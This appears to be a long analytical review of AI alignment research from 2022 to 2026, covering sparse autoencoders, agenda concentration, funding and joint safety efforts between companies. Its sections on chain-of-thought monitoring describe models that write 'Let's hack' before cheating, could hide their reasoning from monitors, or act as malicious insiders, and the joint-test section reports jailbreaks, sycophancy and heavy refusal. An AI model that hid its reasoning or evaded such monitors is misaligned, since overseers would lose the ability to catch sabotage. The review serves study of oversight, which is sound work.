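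The DeepMind team did not think its own result alone justified a change of direction, and it also considered three other studies: *AxBench*, the study by Kantamneni's team, and an earlier attempt to remove knowledge from models. DeepMind researchers had helped write the last two, so the four studies, though they covered different tasks, did not come from four independent groups. The team decided to put less effort into improving sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, but said that some people should still work on them.

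### The defence, and the method in late 2026

According to agarriga, the field then overcorrected. He had not found sparse autoencoders useful in his own work, but thought they were still the best attempt at breaking a model's activations into concepts. He accepted that they explained only about 80% of the variation in activations. But researchers can keep the unexplained part as a separate error term and check whether it matters for the behaviour they are studying. Anthropic used this approach to trace how a model reached particular answers. Agarriga also blamed the similar scores for random models mainly on poor automatic descriptions, not on the autoencoders.

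Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* in 2026 by matching features to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and choosing a suitable steering strength for each feature. With these changes, sparse autoencoders did almost as well as LoRA, a standard way to retrain a model by adding a small number of weights. Asking the model in words to mention the topic still worked better. They also kept only the 50 best matches in each collection, so the result describes well-chosen features, not typical ones. Matching features to tags also requires labelled data, and one attraction of sparse autoencoders had been that they needed none.

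On a later benchmark for making a model answer in a particular language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. After reviewing 138 studies, they recommend first trying a linear probe to detect something already known, and steering activations directly to control a model's output. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding things nobody knew to look for, or for asking many questions with the same set of features.

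This is a much smaller role than many people hoped for in 2024, but work on the method continues, including on steering (*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, November 2026). DeepMind's team has moved further away from the method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks, and urged other researchers to do the same.

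### Crowding, enthusiasm and correction

Whether too many people worked on sparse autoencoders depends on what they could have known in 2024. A method that might have made every later kind of interpretability easier justified a large investment even if it was unlikely to succeed, which is roughly how Smith and colleagues defend the work. Nobody can know what some of these researchers would have found if they had worked on something else. The clearest sign of crowding is that many projects tried to improve the same score, but few tested whether the method was useful.

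Competition for credit could explain this, because researchers could produce a publishable paper in a few months by creating a new design with a better score. But students also followed their mentors' interests, free tools made these projects cheap, and many people thought the method would work. Commercial rivalry is a less likely cause, since the companies published their methods and DeepMind gave away its trained autoencoders. The history of one technique is not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

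Open communication seems to have spread enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faster than tests of them. The negative results of early 2025 came more than a year after the first two papers, although linear probes were available for comparison the whole time. Zollman worried about the opposite case, in which early bad luck makes everyone abandon a good method. In his model, researchers who choose a method always learn whether it works, so they soon leave a bad one. People who used sparse autoencoders mostly learned how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, so more researchers could adopt the method without producing the evidence that would have led some of them to leave it.

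Openness also helped with the correction. Unlike the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model, DeepMind's team published the failures of a method it had promoted. The researchers thought the work unsuitable for a paper and posted it informally on a forum, so a field that shared only polished papers might never have seen it. The effect on other groups is less clear. The estimated number of full-time researchers was higher for 2025 than for 2024, perhaps because many projects had already begun. Nanda's central position had let him spread enthusiasm for the method, and it also gave his doubts a wide audience. His call for pragmatic work could lead researchers to crowd into that area next.

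An earlier test would have taken little work. Suppose 50 people plan to spend a year on a method, and five of them first spend three months comparing it with simple baselines. The test takes 1.25 years of work. If a bad result persuaded 25 people to spend the other nine months on something useful, it would save 18.75 years of work. The test is then worthwhile if the chance of a bad result is above about 7%. But the five testers would give up all the time it takes, so this is another case for the paid exploration that Wu and O'Connor recommend. A funder or mentor could pay for the comparison before supporting dozens of projects that depend on its result.

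## 2022 to 2026: how concentrated the field became, and the dispute over why

Many researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, but whether the whole field was concentrated depends on what everyone else was doing. Nobody keeps a full count of who works on what, and the closest thing is a series of annual reviews of technical safety research that began in 2023. Gavin, one of the first review's compilers, wrote that the active agendas had "changed completely" over the previous five years, and that people in the field had almost no common knowledge of what others had started, renamed or given up.

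### Agendas that grew, shrank and vanished

Each year the compilers guessed how many people worked full time on many of the agendas:

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models by optimising their output | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 500 |
| Working out the mechanisms inside a network | about 80 | over 100 | 100–200 |
| AI control | about 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Studying how structure forms during training | 10 | about 10 | 10–50 |
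| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | no estimate | 1 | 10–100 |
| Emergent misalignment | not yet an agenda | not yet an agenda | 10–50 |

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways.

The compilers spent an hour or two on each entry, and their definitions changed. The entry for control covered only Redwood Research in the first two years and several organisations in the third. The apparent halving in the top row probably reflects a change in whom they counted. The growth of interpretability is more believable. It came after Gavin suggested in 2023, with low confidence, that the agenda already had enough people.

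Some agendas shrank and others became inactive. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that 10–50 people were working on training strong models under the supervision of weaker ones, the best-known work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. A year later, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, the estimate was 2–20. The 2024 review also listed MIRI's agent foundations work in a "graveyard" of inactive projects, along with the Future of Humanity Institute and a four-person project on how language models interact with one another.

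A missing entry can mislead, though. In 2023 Anthropic had a project to make models reason in plain English so that people could check their reasoning. A year later the compilers found no public work from it, and a reader might have concluded that researchers were abandoning the idea. In 2025 the idea reappeared as chain-of-thought monitoring, with 17 listed works and researchers at several companies.

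The lists also contain mistakes, and they grew partly because the compilers searched harder, with help from language models. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. When the compilers published *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader from AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, pointed out that AE Studio's entry gave three titles that did not exist and a critique that nobody had written. The reader wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The compilers replaced the titles.

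### Counting agendas, people and papers

The choice of what to count changes the picture a good deal. Adding up the entries in the 2025 review for three parts of the field gives these totals:

| Part of the field | Entries | Estimated full-time staff | Listed works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models by optimising their output | 6 | over 500 | 43 |
| Interpretability | 14 | about 380–930 | 202 |
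| Theory | 9 | about 14–73, with one entry not estimated | 65 |

Theory accounts for about one in eight agendas, but probably fewer than one in twenty people. Judged by publications, it looks larger than the work that employs over 500 people, because company teams that train commercial models publish little of what they do, while theorists produce little except papers and posts. The staff totals for interpretability are too high because the same person can appear under several agendas.

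A better measure of concentration would take account of how many people each agenda has. One such measure is the effective number of agendas,

1/(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of all researchers who work on one agenda. If a thousand people spread themselves evenly over ten agendas, the effective number is 10. If 910 of them choose one agenda and ten choose each of the others, there are still ten agendas, but the effective number is only 1.2. Nobody can calculate it reliably for alignment from these estimates, but the true figure must be far below 70, the number of agendas in the 2025 review.

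Company publications give another partial view. The 2025 review counted 21 notable works from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. Nearly all the listed titles concern the behaviour, training or internals of existing language models, or the company's own safety plans. DeepMind had published an alignment agenda, but OpenAI had not. A count of papers also misses much of OpenAI's public safety work, which appears in system cards, the reports of about 60 pages that it issues with new models. At each of the five large companies in the review, safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce.

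### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a wider division, between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as bias. They selected 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and examined who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to side, the figure would have been about half.

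The division is real, but less clean than the 83.1% figure makes it look. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields. Their percentages for the two sides add up to the full 83.1%, so they must have either left these mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. They also argue that a few well-connected people hold the fields together, because the top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence would exist in the network whatever the authors worked on.

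Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring subjects, so it is hard to know whether 83.1% is unusual. They left out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears. People can also read work by authors they never write with. Above all, they did not measure divisions among alignment agendas. Their result is evidence that people who study different failures of AI rarely work together. That matters for detecting failures, because two communities with different methods can catch each other's mistakes only if somebody follows the work of both.

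Surveys can help explain why people choose the agendas they do. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, equal to a fifth of the technical staff that McAleese counted a year later. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds answers from members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, for a total of about 375. The company's researchers have since said that most of their colleagues elsewhere agree that no agenda has yet worked out how to make very advanced AI safe. If so, confidence of success does not explain why people have gathered on the popular agendas. However, the respondents were volunteers, and AE Studio has an interest in the result because it promotes what it calls neglected approaches.

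### How much depends on one funder

Outside the companies, the largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The most recent figures covering many agendas are in the 2024 review, which lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. Leaving out Anthropic and the British and American government institutes, 22 entries have an amount, totaling about $72 million. Open Philanthropy was among the funders of 12 of them, which received about $67 million, or 93%.

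Open Philanthropy's own share was smaller than that, because the British government and other donors funded some of the same work and the compilers did not separate the contributions. The largest item was an $18 million joint programme with the US National Science Foundation for academics. Still, the ten entries without Open Philanthropy's support averaged only about $500,000 each, and they included most of the theory work with announced funding.

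The compilers stopped collecting funding amounts in 2025, but they named Coefficient Giving as a funder of at least 20 agendas. Coefficient Giving also paid for their review.

Depending on one funder is risky even if its judgment is good. If a sole funder wrongly rejects a promising agenda 30% of the time, the agenda goes without money that often. Three such funders who make mistakes independently would all reject it less than 3% of the time, but they offer much less protection if they ask the same advisers. A large donor can reduce the problem by giving several people separate budgets and letting each of them approve a grant alone.

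This has little effect on the largest agenda, because companies fund it themselves. A philanthropic funder has the most influence over small groups and agendas with no commercial use, which is where a shared mistake would do the most harm to the field's variety.

### Wentworth's explanation: easy problems keep their researchers

In December 2024, Wentworth's post *The Field of AI Alignment* compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth works on natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds come to form similar concepts.

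The main part of his explanation holds even if no one chooses badly. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on the problem ARC published in 2021, how to make models report what they know. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is making progress on something, but not whether it will ever make a powerful system safe.

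This selection could be strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 people start on hard problems every year and 50 on easy ones, and that 40% of those on hard problems stay for another year, compared with 80% on easy ones. In the long run, three times as many people will work on the easy problems. The effect is stronger if newcomers instead join whatever their mentors work on. If every ten researchers recruit four newcomers a year, the easy group grows by 20% annually while the hard group shrinks by 20%. If the two groups start out equal, the easy group will be nearly eight times as large after five years.

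The calculation would be the same if the easy problems were the important ones. Wentworth accepts this, but in the post he assumes they are not and links to earlier arguments.

He adds that people avoid hard problems even before they have failed at them. Someone working on ARC's problem may notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors used to check it, and wonder how to train a system without trusting any sensor. Having no idea where to begin, the person returns to something easier and justifies the choice later. Companies select advisers in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build general AI will prefer a safety expert whose views are compatible with racing.

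Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. He thinks progress on the central problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience, and he proposes that people with that skill form a mostly separate community.

The best reply came from a reader who reviewed the post a year later and argued that much of this supposed streetlighting was people correctly choosing problems they could make progress on. If a hard problem is ten times as valuable as an easy one, but an additional researcher is only a twentieth as likely to solve it, the easy one is the better choice. This is a good answer if the easy problem has real value for safety, which Wentworth denies. The same reader said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS. Another researcher, Leo Gao, pointed out that most work in many fields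 is poor, and that a few people do good work anyway.

A more sympathetic reviewer liked the account of people turning away from hard problems, but thought researchers with good taste could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the solution. That seems right about science in general, but it is less reassuring if the field has only a few years to find a solution.

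If selection is the main cause, people should leave hard agendas faster than easy ones, and this should happen in universities and non-profits as well as in companies. MIRI's retreat from technical research is consistent with this, since its leaders gave up on a hard problem after years without enough progress. But theoretical work did not disappear between 2024 and 2025. The learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and what it means for them to be aligned, had three people in both years. An agenda can also be small because few people join it, and the annual totals do not show whether this or people leaving is the reason. MATS and the main funders could test Wentworth's account by recording what each newcomer first worked on, how long they stayed and why they stopped.

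### Ngo's explanation: alignment work merged with product work

Ngo puts more weight on who employs the researchers. In *What just happened?* he describes a way of thinking he calls pragmatic alignment, in which researchers justified a project by its likely consequences and almost never accused anyone of misusing such arguments. Because the future could go many ways, someone who wanted to work on a project could usually find a scenario in which it would help.

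One of his examples is WebGPT, a version of GPT that could search the web. In 2021 its supporters at OpenAI described it as alignment research, arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about safety joined the project. According to Ngo, ChatGPT later used much of WebGPT's code.

Ngo thinks that fear of offending powerful people stopped the community from challenging such arguments. He found that he had voted strongly against a forum post by Adam Shimi on the subject, probably because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. He also faults Christiano for not publicly criticising OpenAI while working there, which made Christiano's reputation count in favour of the company's whole strategy.

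Christiano has defended the research on human feedback. *What just happened?* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. He adds that avoiding human feedback would have created an overhang, a gap between what AI could do and what people thought it could do. Progress would then have been slower at first, but more abrupt once people noticed and began to invest. He would also prefer that the first world-transforming AI systems cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a field already spending heavily has less room for a sudden increase.

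Christiano's case is stronger than Ngo allows on the first point, since human comparisons made less difference to InstructGPT than Ngo assumed. Ngo has the better argument on overhangs. Early work usually lets people do more later, so speeding up one part of AI development slows later progress only if something else limits that progress. Ngo observes that people in the field have justified speeding up algorithms, investment and the supply of skilled staff, each time by assuming that something else was the limit. Chip supply could still be a limit, although he thinks recent investment has weakened that argument too. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if OpenAI's safety researchers had refused to work on human feedback.

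If employment is the main cause, researchers should be most concentrated inside companies, on methods that improve products. The largest agenda fits this prediction very well. So do safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, which over 100 people worked on in 2025, mostly with company funding.

Much of the other evidence fits Ngo's account less well. Anthropic had 13 safety teams in 2025, including one that tests the company's own alignment methods and one concerned with model welfare. Google was still paying for research on debate. Companies also published results that made their products look bad, such as Anthropic's experiments in which models behaved like malicious insiders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he can rarely make researchers work on anything in particular. He has an interest in saying so, but if it is even partly true, companies influence agendas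 more through hiring and computing budgets than through orders. Ngo's account also does little to explain why university groups and non-profits have crowded into interpretability, which has so far sold few products.

### Better models as an explanation

A simpler possibility is that researchers turned to experiments because suitable AI systems had become available. In 2015 nobody could test whether an AI system would deceive its overseers to keep its goals, because no system understood its situation well enough. By 2024 a student could run a version of the experiment on a downloaded model and get a result within days.

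If this is the main cause, an agenda should grow soon after the models that make it possible appear, both inside and outside companies. Monitoring a model's reasoning is the clearest case. In September 2024, companies began to release models that write out long chains of reasoning, and within about a year the estimated number of people monitoring such reasoning rose from one to between 10 and 100. Research on emergent misalignment grew as fast. Researchers at OpenAI, the non-profit Truthful AI and elsewhere produced 17 listed works on it in its first year, although the finding had no obvious commercial use.

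The selection Wentworth describes would take longer, because it works through people giving up and others replacing them. Growth this fast means that many people changed topic or arrived at once. They may still have chosen these topics because results came easily, and his explanation and the argument from better models are hardest to tell apart on this point.

Better models cannot explain every change. They should have made it easier to study how weak models can supervise strong ones, but that agenda shrank when OpenAI closed the team behind it. The availability of experiments also doesn't prove that researchers have divided themselves well among agendas. Researchers can quickly test whether a method works on present models, and such tests led DeepMind's team to move away from sparse autoencoders. These experiments provide much less evidence about far more capable systems, so a field that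 follows quick feedback may neglect questions about those systems until someone can build one.

On these measurements, better models best explain which agendas appeared after 2023, and company employment best explains why one agenda is so much larger than the others. Wentworth's selection effect is plausible and would help explain why theory stays small, but it has the least direct evidence.

### Can a shared community narrow the field without rivalry?

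People may end up with the same ideas even when they are not competing. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, examines the habits and institutions through which AI safety researchers decide what counts as knowledge. It traces the community to three ideas that brought several groups together: effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and AI safety itself. It then describes how these ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

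Career advice, a shared forum and prize competitions can each make people think alike without setting them against one another. For four years the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked technical safety research as its top recommendation, and in 2024 it put governance research first. A newcomer who takes its advice, reads the same forum as everyone else and enters a competition to solve a problem that established researchers chose will find it hard to form a different view of what the problem is.

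If ten newcomers form their own opinions, and each has a 10% chance of deciding to work on an unusual agenda, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. If the ten instead split between following two respected people, each of whom has the same 10% chance of favouring the agenda, the chance falls to 19% without anyone competing.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to study one community, so they cannot say whether it is narrower than others. Structural biologists and economists also share textbooks, teachers and prizes. Alignment may differ because it developed largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. *Contesting AI Safety*, in Tech Policy Press, says the culture that Ahmed's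 group described now drives much of AI research and policy. It also cites a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people, so the central worry is much older than the community.

The same community has also protected unusual work. Few university departments would have hired people to work on agent foundations or the learning-theoretic agenda, but forums and small donors kept both going for years. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, remembers a decade in which research partners began with a sense of a common project and then slowly drifted apart over matters of taste. They diverged on their own, even though they had the same friends, forums and founding texts. Demski noticed their ideas coming together again only in 2025.

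Stricter rules of evidence might reduce the influence of shared opinion. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, with a scoring system that journals, funders and companies could use. Its requirements include independent checks of important claims and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Four levels of disclosure would let researchers show dangerous or commercially sensitive details to a reviewer without making them public.

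Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case results or deliberate attempts to make the method fail. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research, because the true rate is probably below 28% even allowing for the tiny sample.

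That conclusion goes too far. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper usually can't cite them. Conjecture's early sparse autoencoder experiment would also have failed this test, although several people repeated it within months. Navaie would have to look at later papers to find out how often results are verified. The sample was also small, and one person did all the scoring. A larger study with a second scorer is under way.

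Rivalry also creates a problem for the proposal, as Navaie recognises. A team that adopts the code alone will spend time on checks while others publish first, so journals or funders would have to require everyone to adopt it. They would also need to apply it differently to different agendas. An outside team can attack a safety filter within a week, but a new theory of agency may contain only a proof to check, and a correct proof does not establish that the theory describes real AI systems. If funders scored both the same way, researchers would have one more reason to work on the filter.

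## 2025 and 2026: joint safety work between competing companies

Competing AI companies have a reason to work on safety checks together, because if they all adopt the same checks, none falls behind by being careful. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and their announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, put safety research first among the body's aims. By 2026 the Forum had workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security, and on companies' frameworks for handling dangerous models. It had none devoted to alignment, and the main joint projects on alignment began outside the Forum.

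### A joint paper on models' written reasoning

In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six at the UK AI Security Institute. One of the DeepMind authors, Shane Legg, also co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

Korbak and colleagues recommend having another AI system read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flag signs of harmful intent. When models cheat or sabotage a task, they often write something like "Let's hack" first.

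On hard tasks, a model may have to reason in writing. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as text, so part of any long enough calculation must appear in the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and further training could change that tendency.

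Developers could lose this opportunity in several ways. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to hide its intentions. If they reward only correct final answers, its reasoning may drift into text that nobody can read. They could also adopt a design that reasons in numbers instead of text.

Rivals might need an agreement because models whose reasoning people can't read could turn out to be more capable. A company that kept to readable reasoning would then fall behind competitors that didn't. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to converge on standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results with new models and consider them before release. However, they wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't commit any company to these steps.

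Standard tests would still leave open how much monitoring is enough. Suppose one action in a thousand is sabotage, and a monitor flags 90% of sabotage and 5% of everything else. It flags about 51 of every thousand actions, and on average fewer than one of those is sabotage. The monitor is nearly useless if a person has to investigate each flag, but it may be well worth using if the developer can have the model redo the flagged step instead.

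The agenda predates the paper, which reports no new experiments and draws on studies by OpenAI and others that had already caught models misbehaving this way. The paper's main contribution was a common list of open questions, such as whether models can hide their reasoning on purpose and which kinds of training make that reasoning harder to follow. The agenda grew quickly in 2025, but the reasoning models it depends on had only just appeared, so it is hard to credit the paper with much of that growth.

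*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) later took up one of those questions. It notes that recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring, but reports that developers may be able to preserve readable reasoning by training for it directly. This worked whether or not a model's reasoning had already become hard to monitor. Nobody knows yet whether the gains would survive further training or a model that was trying to evade the monitor.

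### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which ChatGPT used at the time.

OpenAI found Claude very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one set of tests, both Claude models and o3 protected a secret password against every attack. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions that tend to make models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more facts.

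Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, and that o3 behaved most robustly. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI seems to have learned less about its own models from Anthropic's tests than one might hope. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, and that the reasoning models had also done better in its internal tests. The public learned more, because OpenAI released its first public evaluations of sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) only in August, with GPT-5, after Anthropic had tested the older models for it. The most useful finding about Claude was probably its refusal rate, which a developer that counted only false statements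 could have mistaken for a success.

The exercise also checked the tests themselves. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI found some of Anthropic's tests valuable because they covered questions its own tests usually didn't, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

These results are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. OpenAI knew its own models better and had not tried to make the comparison exact. It had also developed some of its attacks against its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Both companies tested only released models, so even an alarming result could not have prevented their release. Lawfare suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

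Anthropic and OpenAI remained commercial rivals after the tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models soon afterwards in a dispute over the terms of use. Both companies called the dispute unrelated to the tests.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, that the fund had grown to £27 million, and that 60 projects in eight countries would receive the first grants.

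The fund invited proposals on complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, cryptography and cognitive science, as well as interpretability and AI control. Several of these subjects have few alignment researchers and little immediate commercial use. A complexity theorist might, for example, study when a judge with limited time can trust the outcome of a debate between two models. Irving, who now works at the institute, and his colleagues raised this problem in 2018.

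Here competitors contribute to a shared fund without having to agree on a method, and most of the work goes to people outside the companies. This is close to the paid exploration that Wu and O'Connor recommend. It is too early to say how good the research will be, since many of the projects are less than a year old. The institute also has a large influence over which ideas get funded, so a fund with many partners could still repeat one organisation's mistakes across all its projects.

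### Standards and competition law in late 2026

In September 2026, companies began to discuss much closer coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed it. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

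As part of this work, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned a joint standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who proposed copying the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

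The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the body's planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of this testing. They had discussed Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers but had not yet approached everyone on their list. Some people in the industry feared the standards would become a barrier for other developers, especially those who release their models' weights.

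Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for a good reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together on safety would bring antitrust scrutiny. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, while Amodei had asked the government for a narrow one. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data.

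On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The complaint was about slowing development rather than publishing safety tests, but it could make company lawyers more cautious about joint work in general. Research that companies publish for everyone is probably easier to defend than research they exchange in private, so the legal risk may favour open collaboration over closed groups.

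On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Its four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported the accord under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

In early December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and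 the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten general commitments on responsible development, as LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. By then the companies had agreed on paper to a good deal of oversight, but they had not agreed on who should pursue which research agenda.

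### What the companies kept back

Companies that share tests and principles may still withhold the evidence others need most. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

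This resembles MIRI's reason for secrecy in 2018, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same information from its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, because both would lead to the same redactions. This was still better than complete secrecy, since METR saw the evidence and could publish a conclusion that did not depend only on Anthropic's word. But other alignment researchers could not check METR's reasoning, or use the details to judge how soon their own work would be needed.

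OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers also concerned contact with METR. In October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on the 2025 monitoring paper before joining OpenAI. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

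The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have been enforcing the kind of rule that lets a company show sensitive material to its staff and outside evaluators, as it says, or punishing people for helping an evaluator, as the researchers say. In either case, researchers at OpenAI may now be less willing to talk to outsiders unless the company makes clear what they can share. A written agreement between a company and its evaluator, with named contacts and a way to settle disputes, would protect both sides better than leaving each researcher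 to guess what is allowed.

### New research or common tests

The projects differ a good deal in which agendas they support:

| Project | Agenda | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper on written reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Open questions and a call for standard tests |
| Mutual tests by Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluation of model behaviour | Checks by a rival with different tests |
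| Alignment Project | Many, from theory to interpretability and control | Money for outside research |
| Planned standards body | Evaluation and incident reporting | Common standards |
| White House accord | Controls and auditing | Deadlines for company procedures |

Four of the five joint projects in the table are about evaluating, monitoring or controlling models, and only the Alignment Project was designed to support a wide range of agendas. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic said it wanted the mutual tests, among other aims, to "establish production-ready best practices". The table leaves out informal contact between researchers, which may have produced ideas that nobody recorded as joint work. Judging by the public record, though, collaboration between the companies has mainly standardised work that was already under way.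 The models of sharing predict this, because rivals lose less by sharing a test than by sharing a better training method.

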